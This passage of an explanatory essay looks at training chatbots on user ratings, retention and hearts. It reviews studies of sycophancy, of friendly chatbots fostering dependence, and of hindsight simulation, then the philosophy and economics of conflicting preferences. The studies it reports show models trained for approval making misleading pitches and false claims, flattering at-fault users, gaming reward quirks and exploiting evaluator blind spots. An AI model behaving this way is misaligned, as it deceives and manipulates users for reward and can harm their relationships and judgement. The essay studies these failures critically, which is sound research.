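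El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", in which models compete more successfully but become less honest and safe. In sales, the evidence for this trade-off is weak. Training Qwen on the audience's choices alone increased its misleading pitches by 57%, the largest relative increase in that task, but the model won only 50.1% of comparisons, which is almost no gain. The 57% increase was also only about five extra pitches in a test set of 1,024.

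The election results are stronger because both models won more votes and made more false claims, but the results depended on how the researchers described the voters. When El and Zou replaced the voters' biographies with basic facts such as age and income, false claims no longer increased on average, although populist language and misleading sales pitches still did.

Simulated judges are a particular problem for research on regret. A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so it can't find out that the case isn't silicone, return it or warn anyone else. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know more than the simulation and punish invented claims. They also warn that a model playing the audience may favour text in its own style. In their test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches about as often as the simulated customers had, which suggests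 that simulation can predict which pitch people find persuasive.

### Hearts and return visits from real users

Meta has since trained a chatbot on users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave real users one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts.

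A small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased it by 28%, or about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot learned to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give hearts when they say goodbye.

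Han and colleagues write in their summary that the chatbot stayed helpful and safe, but both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety under their own reward models. With the smaller weight, the loss of helpfulness was slight. Safety conflicted with earning hearts because people seldom give one to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Meta's experiment confirms that a chatbot will exploit quirks in how its users react, but the researchers report nothing like the targeted harm in the simulations. They used a milder reward alongside two others, and they examined tone and average scores, which would be unlikely to reveal bad advice given to a few people.

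*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that improved chatbots already in public use but chose not to train them directly on such reactions. The team found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skip it when the chatbot asks a useful question early on. Reward models trained on these ratings also gave too much weight to whether the user had been happy earlier in the conversation. The team used these models' predictions only as an extra score for ranking draft replies.

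Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model to predict many user reactions to a reply at once, including whether the user would voice an insight, complain, or return within a few days (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). The researchers used this model to select replies in conversations with simulated users. A second model then read each conversation and predicted whether the user would come back.

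Selecting replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return had little effect on retention, because a single reply rarely changes whether someone opens the app next week. Selecting for a combination of 26 reactions more than doubled the gain, but selecting only for replies that users would agree with produced 95% of the combination's gain. A company that judged its chatbot by retention would therefore see almost no difference between a balanced reward and one that favours telling people what they want to hear.

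When Zhu and colleagues rewarded agreement and similar signs of approval, simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. The researchers concluded that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages instead drew out rumination. Rewarding both raised positive feeling without significantly changing distress.

The company then trained a chatbot on the combined reward and reports that, in a live A/B test, it improved both retention and signs of progress such as insight. Those signs are better evidence of benefit than Chai had, but they come from the company's own study and describe what people wrote to the chatbot, not whether their symptoms improved. The researchers say symptom surveys were too burdensome to use at this scale. They cite earlier work in which people who used Ash more improved more, although people who are improving may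 also be more willing to keep using it.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish enjoying an experience, which they call "liking", from being motivated to seek it, which they call "wanting". The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel a stronger pull towards the machines while enjoying them less. Retention measures whether users want to return to a chatbot, and a reply that keeps a conversation going is also a sign of wanting. A heart reaction comes closer to measuring liking, but only at the moment the user gives it.

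Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both over a month. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that, when added, made the model act more like a friend, joking, displaying emotion and showing interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to 1 (intensely friendly). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

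After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the friendly versions and had come to like the cold ones more. They found the two about equally helpful throughout. Most preference data are collected after one conversation, and a developer who compared the versions at that point would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness by a factor of almost three.

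Measures of wanting followed a different pattern. Each week the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it increased over the month while the sense of being understood declined. After four weeks, but not after a single conversation, people who had talked to those versions were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

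Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a friendliness strength of 0.5 and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. The researchers placed 100 existing models on the same scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and newer models tended to score higher.

People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, though this benefit also faded. Over the month, these versions had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection, or on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to detect even a small average effect. Some people could still have benefited while others were harmed.

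Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For most people, both rose or both fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers see as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, as users of companion apps tend to do, it happened to one extra person in every 11.

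The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Participants followed a schedule, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have used the friendly versions more. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some of it may have been ordinary sadness at the end of a routine. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not significantly raise that share. The clearest sign that the chatbot changed what people wanted is the change in their plans for AI companionship, though the trial recorded these as stated plans rather than behaviour.

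### Misreading a preference and changing it

A chatbot trained on reactions can fail Ruth by mistaking an impulse she already has for a preference, or by changing her so that she gives higher ratings. As an example of the first, suppose she shows it a poem every week and rates flattery 8 and honest comments 6, although on reflection she values the honest comments more. Her tastes don't change, but the reward reflects her impulse instead of her considered preference.

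In the second case, she at first rates honest comments 6 and flattery 5. After two weeks of flattery she comes to depend on it, and from then on rates flattery 9 and honest comments 3. Over ten weeks, honesty would earn the chatbot 60 points and flattery 82. Her ratings would be accurate each week, but ten weeks of flattery are worth only 50 points by her original tastes.

A chatbot that maximises only its next rating would flatter Ruth in the first case but be honest in the second, where flattery gets lower ratings at first. It would benefit from changing her only if its training credited a reply with ratings that come weeks later. The first failure therefore requires no planning ahead, while the second becomes more likely as developers reward longer-term results such as return visits. Developers who track ratings for longer to detect users' later disappointment may also end up rewarding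 dependence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for the second case. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. The framework has a separate one for each state that the person's preferences might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same reply can then be good by one reward function and bad by another, as flattery is for Ruth before and after she changes. The paper argues that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

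Williams and colleagues place their results mostly in the first category. Their simulated users had fixed tastes, and the chatbot found ways to exploit them. The advice setting comes closer to the second, because the chatbot raised its ratings by getting users to do something they had been unsure about. Most training looked only one or two turns ahead. With up to ten turns, training became too unstable to show whether looking further ahead made the harm worse.

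In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendly chatbot changed what real people said they wanted. But the researchers, not a training process, chose how friendly each version was. None of these experiments shows a chatbot learning from real users to change their preferences for a higher reward. Such learning could explain some of the retention gains at Chai and Slingshot, but neither company measured whether its users' preferences had changed.

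Asking Ruth again once the moment has passed can reveal that the chatbot misread her preferences, but not that it changed them. To detect such a change, a developer would need to randomly assign some users to a version that doesn't flatter, then ask both groups after a few months to rate the same set of answers. If the flattered group rated flattery higher, the chatbot would have caused some of that group's preference for it.

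## Personal advice: answers people prefer and what follows from them

A chatbot's answer can also harm someone by influencing what she does next. Suppose Ruth missed her sister's birthday dinner to finish a report, and her sister has stopped replying to her messages. Ruth asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It could reply that she had a deadline and her sister is overreacting, or it could say that her sister probably felt unimportant and suggest an apology. Ruth rates the answer before acting on it, so her rating can't reflect how the quarrel turns out.

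Researchers also can't look up who is right in a family quarrel, so they have compared chatbots' advice with other people's and begun to measure how the advice affects those who receive it.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models on three sets of material. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and it included only posts where the crowd had judged the poster to be at fault. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature on a university document.

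For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o labelled each answer according to whether it affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers then calculated

Endorsement rate = affirming answers / (affirming answers + disapproving answers)

and left out answers that were neutral or affirmed the user only by implication.

In Cheng and colleagues' data, the rate at which the models affirmed users was about 49 percentage points higher than the human rate. They write this as "49% more often than humans", and press accounts have repeated it as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. On the advice requests, people's endorsement rate was 39%, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%.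 An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives rates for each model that range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets, which were 48 points above people on the advice requests, 51% on the Reddit posts and 47% on the harmful actions.

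However, the endorsement rate leaves out most of the answers. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers to the advice requests were neutral or only implicitly affirming, as were 68% of the human answers. Across all answers, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people, and explicitly disapproved about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. Much of the gap in endorsement rates therefore comes from how rarely the models explicitly disapproved.

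The result for the Reddit posts is hard to interpret. When the models had to reply with one of two verdicts, they sided with the poster in 51% of cases, about the same as random verdicts would have. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%. Distinguishing sycophancy from poor judgement would also require knowing how often the models sided with posters the crowd had judged not at fault. Whatever the cause, a user who was at fault had about an even chance of being told that she wasn't.

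The models also differed widely. On the harmful actions, the endorsement rate was 22% for a small Qwen model and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

### What people did with a supportive answer

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit dilemmas. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out. Reddit users had judged the poster at fault in all four, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read an answer that sided with either the poster or the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers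 had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. The table shows by how many points the ratings of those who got the supportive answer differed from the others'.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
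|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, answer said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. A friendly tone made no significant difference to either measure. Participants trusted an answer less if they believed it came from an AI, but the answer influenced their judgement just as much.

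In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody sent the messages. The instructions in the first experiment also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have prompted some of the admissions.

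People still preferred the supportive answers, rating them 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusting them more. In the live chats, they also rated their likelihood of asking the same chatbot about similar problems 13% higher.

Whether the supportive answers served people worse depends on who was at fault. In the imagined dilemmas, a crowd had at least judged this. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to back down. Apologising can also be a mistake if someone has done nothing wrong and the other person uses the apology against her. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, but did not find out whether anyone apologised, whether the relationships recovered, or whether participants later wished they had heard something else.

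The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral answers because people often read them as agreement. A University of Michigan study with 482 American adults, described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, helps separate the two effects. Participants chose what to do in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and rated their confidence before and after an AI response. Agreement made them more confident. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them less interested in using AI for such conversations. These results suggest that supportive answers account for much of the gap, and that criticism may drive people away without changing their minds.

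### Enjoying one conversation and learning from another

People might prefer agreement and still recognise that criticism is more useful. Hall and Hart (2026), writing in *Computers in Human Behavior*, asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

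People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more detail, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This agrees with a check by Cheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to those of the study's supportive chatbot than its critical one.

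The evidence that people learned more is limited. As Lee describes it, participants reported their own learning, and nobody tested whether they understood their partners better a week later. A person who disagrees with a chatbot may also write more because she is defending herself. Since each participant talked to only one chatbot, nobody knowingly gave up learning for enjoyment.

In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by contrast, 500 Americans each had short, unlabelled conversations about a personal problem with all three kinds of chatbot (sycophantic, neutral and challenging). They then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

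Their reasons matter more than the size of the majority. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one more often said its advice was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic chatbot for its company, and a developer would be mistaken to read their choices as a preference for its advice.

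Other users do seem to mistake sycophantic chatbots for impartial ones. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, participants spontaneously called the supportive chatbot objective about as often (7%) as the critical one (8%). Ruth might think less of an answer she took for impartial if she knew the chatbot would have sided with her sister had her sister asked.

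### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

Ratings mostly held steady over the three weeks, though they should have fallen if experience had led people to regret the chatbot's agreement. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to follow the advice than people with the neutral one. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also grew faster. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of friendly chatbots faded over a month, so the attraction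 of agreement may last longer than that of friendliness. But three weeks is a short time in which to discover that ending a friendship was a mistake.

The benefits did not extend beyond the conversations. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one made no detectable difference to people's wellbeing, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong). People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as the neutral chatbot's users did. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

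Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. The fall was small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

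Some expected harms did not appear. The sycophantic chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In a separate study with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the large effects Cheng and colleagues found may be partly due to their harshly critical comparison. That comparison doesn't explain the Michigan result, in which agreement raised people's confidence above its starting level.

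A participant who became somewhat less satisfied with her friends would also find it hard to trace the change to the chatbot. She can't see how she would have felt without the advice, so she might say in a later survey that it was excellent. We can detect the loss only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

### Ratings after people had acted

The closest evidence on regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers used automated, privacy-preserving methods to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, leave her with value judgements that are not really hers, or lead her to act against her own values. A chatbot that tells Ruth her sister is a narcissist and writes a message cutting the sister off could do all three.

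Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would amount to about 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were much higher in personal matters, but software development, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, lowered the overall average.

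Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others. Ratings fell below the usual level when the conversation suggested that a user had actually acted against her values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers, but they stayed high when she appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

If Ruth sends her sister the message Claude wrote, gets a hurt reply, and returns to the conversation, she has a reason to press thumbs-down. But if Claude convinces her that her sister has always envied her, she may read the hurt reply as further proof of envy and press thumbs-up again. Later feedback can't reveal a mistake that the person never discovers, as with the YouTube viewers who were satisfied by flat-Earth videos.

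These ratings come from different conversations, so they do not show the same people changing their minds, and few users rate anything. The researchers can tell that someone acted on advice only if she mentions it to Claude, and people may be more likely to return and say so when things have gone badly. If a conversation is classed as harmful partly because the user complained, low ratings in that category are partly a result of how it was defined. The evidence is consistent with some people liking agreeable advice and regretting it after they follow it, but it can't show how many do.

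### Judging advice by simulated consequences

A developer could try to collect such regrets deliberately. Hindsight feedback is a judgement that someone gives after seeing what followed from a choice. Waiting for real consequences is slow, however, and somebody has to suffer the bad ones. *RLHS* (2025), whose title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences instead. Applied to Ruth's question, the method would work as follows:

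1. The chatbot answers her question.
2. A language model simulates what she does next and what happens as a result.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, sees the answer and the simulated outcome, and only then gives a rating.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings in the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

The purpose is to stop the chatbot from earning reward by raising false hopes. When Ruth rates an answer immediately, she has to guess how things will turn out, and the answer itself influences her guess:

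Immediate rating = average satisfaction over the outcomes Ruth expects after reading the answer

Hindsight rating = average satisfaction over the outcomes in the simulation

In an invented example, the agreeable answer persuades Ruth not to apologise to her sister. Her satisfaction will be 8 out of 10 if her sister comes round and 2 if the quarrel drags on. The answer has convinced her that her sister will come round, so she rates it 8. The other answer leads her to apologise, and her satisfaction would then be 7 if her sister accepts and 4.5 if she doesn't. Ruth correctly expects an 80% chance that her sister will accept, so she rates this answer 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 6.5. Ordinary training would favour the agreeable answer because she rates it higher.

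If Ruth doesn't apologise, the true chance that the quarrel drags on is 60%. An accurate simulation would therefore give the agreeable answer an average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and training would favour the apology. Averaging over many simulated outcomes also removes the luck involved in real regret.

*RLHS* reports tests of chatbots that advise users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In simulations and in experiments with people, chatbots trained on hindsight ratings served users' needs significantly better than those trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. Unlike the simulated customers in El and Zou's experiments, a customer in a hindsight simulation receives the goods before giving a verdict, so if she wanted a waterproof watch, she finds out whether she got one.

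The method tolerates some error in the simulated consequences. In Ruth's case, the agreeable answer would still rate lower, at 5.6, if the simulation put the chance of a lasting quarrel at 40% instead of 60%. The ranking reverses only if the simulated chance is below 25%. *RLHS* claims more broadly, on theoretical grounds, that hindsight ratings reduce the incentive to mislead even when the chatbot's own model of the world generates the outcomes. This is plausible, because the chatbot can no longer gain from making Ruth more hopeful than the simulated outcomes justify.

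But the simulation's errors could be systematic. A language model that tends to side with users might also predict too often that their sisters will forgive them. The evaluator would then see a good outcome and reward the agreeable answer with more confidence than before. Training could make this worse if the chatbot learns to give the kinds of advice that the simulation is too optimistic about. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly exploited GPT-4o mini's blind spots.

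Personal advice is also harder to simulate than shopping. A shop can check whether a watch is waterproof. The outcome of a quarrel may take years to become clear, and it depends on a sister who can be simulated only from Ruth's side of the story. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss the complicated causes in processes with many stages, and suggests adapting the simulated outcomes over time to the context and the user's behaviour. A simulation of typical sisters could still be badly wrong for someone with an unusual one. If Ruth's sister uses every apology to extract money from her, advice that works for most people would hurt Ruth.

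### When people need validation

People sometimes have good reasons to want agreement, which the discussion so far has treated as something to correct. Someone who has left a violent partner and wonders whether she overreacted may need to hear that she didn't, and that answer isn't sycophantic because the facts support it. Someone who has just lost her father may want an hour of sympathy before she hears anything about how she treated him. An evaluator who scored her conversation for balance would overlook that she wanted sympathy first.

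Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human answers they used as a baseline are not ideal either. The answers came from columnists and popular Reddit comments, and one commenter told a person asking for help that she was toxic and deluded, which is harsher than most friends would be. A chatbot that affirmed people in 39% of its explicit judgements would match these advisers, but nobody has shown that people who followed their advice did better.

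Criticism also has drawbacks. If disagreement makes people stop asking without changing their minds, as the Michigan study suggests, a critical chatbot may help fewer people than a gentle one. Participants who chose the sycophantic chatbot in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues said they felt understood, which is a benefit in itself. They did not claim the advice was better, so pointing out that it wasn't would not refute them.

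This is a good defence of sympathy, but a weaker one of telling people they were right. A chatbot can tell Ruth that it must hurt to have her sister ignore her, and that missing the dinner probably hurt her sister too. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, informal tone did not change the effect of either verdict, so people can apparently take in criticism from a friendly source. Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested a similar combination on political topics with 1,035 American adults. Chatbots that argued against people's views left them with less extreme ones. When the chatbot also accepted their position and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. Political opinions differ from family quarrels, but the result suggests that a chatbot can accept someone's position and still challenge it.

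Developers may find it hard to train a chatbot to be warm without also training it to reassure people falsely. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026) warns that warmer chatbots are more likely to validate users' incorrect beliefs, especially when those users reveal that they are vulnerable. So the users who most need sympathy may also be the most likely to receive false reassurance with it.

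What people say they want from AI in general differs from what they choose. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, 77% of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries told the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, that they wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. The majority who chose a sycophantic chatbot were thinking about a particular problem. Both preferences could be sincere, since a person may want to hear the other side about most things and still want comfort after a quarrel.

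A chatbot could ask Ruth at the start whether she wants sympathy, an opinion or help deciding what to do. She would choose before seeing any flattering answer, as she would with a ChatGPT style setting. If she chose sympathy and was glad of it a month later, that would be reasonable evidence that she endorsed it. But asking for sympathy tonight isn't the same as asking to be told that she did nothing wrong. If she did do something wrong, she may need to know that before she decides whether to call her sister.

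## Which of two conflicting preferences is the person's own

A request that Ruth makes in advance is a good guide only if it deserves more weight than what she does later. Suppose she scrolls through clips at midnight and at breakfast wishes she had gone to bed at eleven. The service has a record of the scrolling and could learn about the regret by asking her. Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the preference she has at breakfast is the one to follow, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. Philosophers and economists disagree about which preference a service should follow, and some doubt that the question always has an answer.

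### Desires about desires

People have desires about their own desires, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). At midnight, Ruth wants to watch another clip and also wants to sleep. If she wants her desire for sleep to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take drugs.

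Frankfurt thought that an addict who takes a drug while wanting to resist it can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. If Ruth is like this addict, the wish to sleep is hers in a way that the wish to scroll is not. But she might be a contented night owl who wants to be moved by her love of clips. Or she might be what Frankfurt called a wanton, who has conflicting desires but no preference about which one she acts on. The service would record the same clicks in all three cases.

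One objection is that a second-order volition is just another desire. If the wish for sleep counts as Ruth's own only when a further desire supports it, that further desire seems to need support too. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning she is no longer divided about which desire she stands behind. This may explain what makes a desire hers, but not whether acting on it is good for her. Some people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were probably wholehearted, and they could still have been wrong about what it did for them. Frankfurt was mainly explaining free will and responsibility, and the philosopher Greenspan considers how parts of his account might apply to criminal cases.

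Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a theory of what is good for a person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie who made no errors of reasoning would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, and for Railton this is what makes the fluids good for him. The informed person is an adviser, so what they would enjoy themselves doesn't matter. An all-knowing Ruth would have no use for a history documentary, but she might still want the real Ruth to watch one.

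A designer can't consult an all-knowing Ruth but could give the real one more information. The service might tell her that she rated her days 4 out of 10 after late nights and 7 after early ones, and ask what she wants it to do at eleven. But if she already knew the pattern, as smokers may know the risks, she might still give one answer at midnight and another at breakfast. Railton's adviser, the all-knowing Ruth, is supposed to judge between the two answers, but a designer can only guess what she would decide.

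### Choosing fewer options

Some economists have looked for the conflict in people's choices instead of asking what people want to want. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. In standard theory, an extra option can't make a menu worse, because the person can ignore it. If she prefers the menu without that option, this suggests the option is a temptation.

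In their model, each option has a commitment value u, which is what it would be worth if it were the only option, and a temptation value v. She chooses the option with the highest total of u and v. The value of the menu is

Menu value = (the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu)

Suppose Ruth decides at nine in the evening whether to leave her phone in the kitchen. Sleeping has a commitment value of 10 and no temptation value, and scrolling has a commitment value of 4. The results depend on how tempting scrolling is.

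| Temptation value of scrolling | Menu value, phone in the kitchen | Menu value, phone by the bed | What she does with the phone by the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Sleeps |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | Sleeps |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | Scrolls |

When the temptation is 5, Ruth resists it, but the effort takes away half the value of the night. The service's records would show that she went to bed on time, but not that the phone had bothered her. Her decision to leave the phone in the kitchen, which is also a revealed preference, would show that loss.

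Menu choices are ambiguous too, since Ruth might leave the phone in the kitchen because its light wakes her husband. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* also argues that set betweenness, one of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, rules out plausible kinds of temptation, because it implies that combining two menus can't produce one worse than both. Suppose a video app keeps Ruth up on half of all nights and a game keeps her up on the other half. Having both on her phone is then worse than having either one alone, because she loses every night instead of half of them.

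Even a clear menu choice doesn't show which of Ruth's conflicting preferences a system should follow. Gul and Pesendorfer's method recovers a commitment ranking and a temptation ranking from her choices, but treating the commitment ranking as the measure of her welfare requires a further assumption. Leaving her phone in the kitchen at nine and going down to fetch it at midnight are both her choices.

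The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule for deciding which choices count. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the rule separates a person's options from the "ancillary conditions", which may affect her choice but which a planner considers irrelevant to her welfare. Ruth's options might be bed and two more hours of clips, and the condition might be the time at which she decides. If she picks bed at both noon and midnight, the planner can conclude that bed is better for her, but if she picks bed at noon and clips at midnight, the planner has to accept that her choices don't rank the two.

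Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the number of such ties by discarding choices people make when something impairs their ability to take in information, process it or do what they mean to do. Tiredness might disqualify Ruth's midnight choice, leaving her noon choice in favour of bed. But the designer would need evidence of impairment other than the choices themselves.

The noon choice may not be sound either. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, or the workers who had just had lunch may have forgotten what hunger was like, since hungry people can imagine future hunger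 more vividly. A rested Ruth at noon might similarly forget how much she enjoys the clips at the end of a hard day.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante and colleagues doubt that such conflicts always have a correct answer. They criticise "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. They argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell, although nobody has explained how such an agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

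An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, although both groups could leave with either one. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The students may not have had a price in mind until someone asked, in which case the way the question was posed helped create the price they gave.

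Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may find no reason that settles how much health the pleasure is worth. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, and removing every flaw in Joe's reasoning would not uncover a fixed preference. Similarly, Ruth might weigh the fun of the clips against an hour's sleep with perfect care and find that neither is better.

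This argument has less force when a person keeps trying to change. Infante and colleagues accept that a model of two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, and that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. Ruth resembles the drug user if she deletes the app every month and always reinstalls it, but she is more like the students with the mugs if she has one late night and mildly regrets it.

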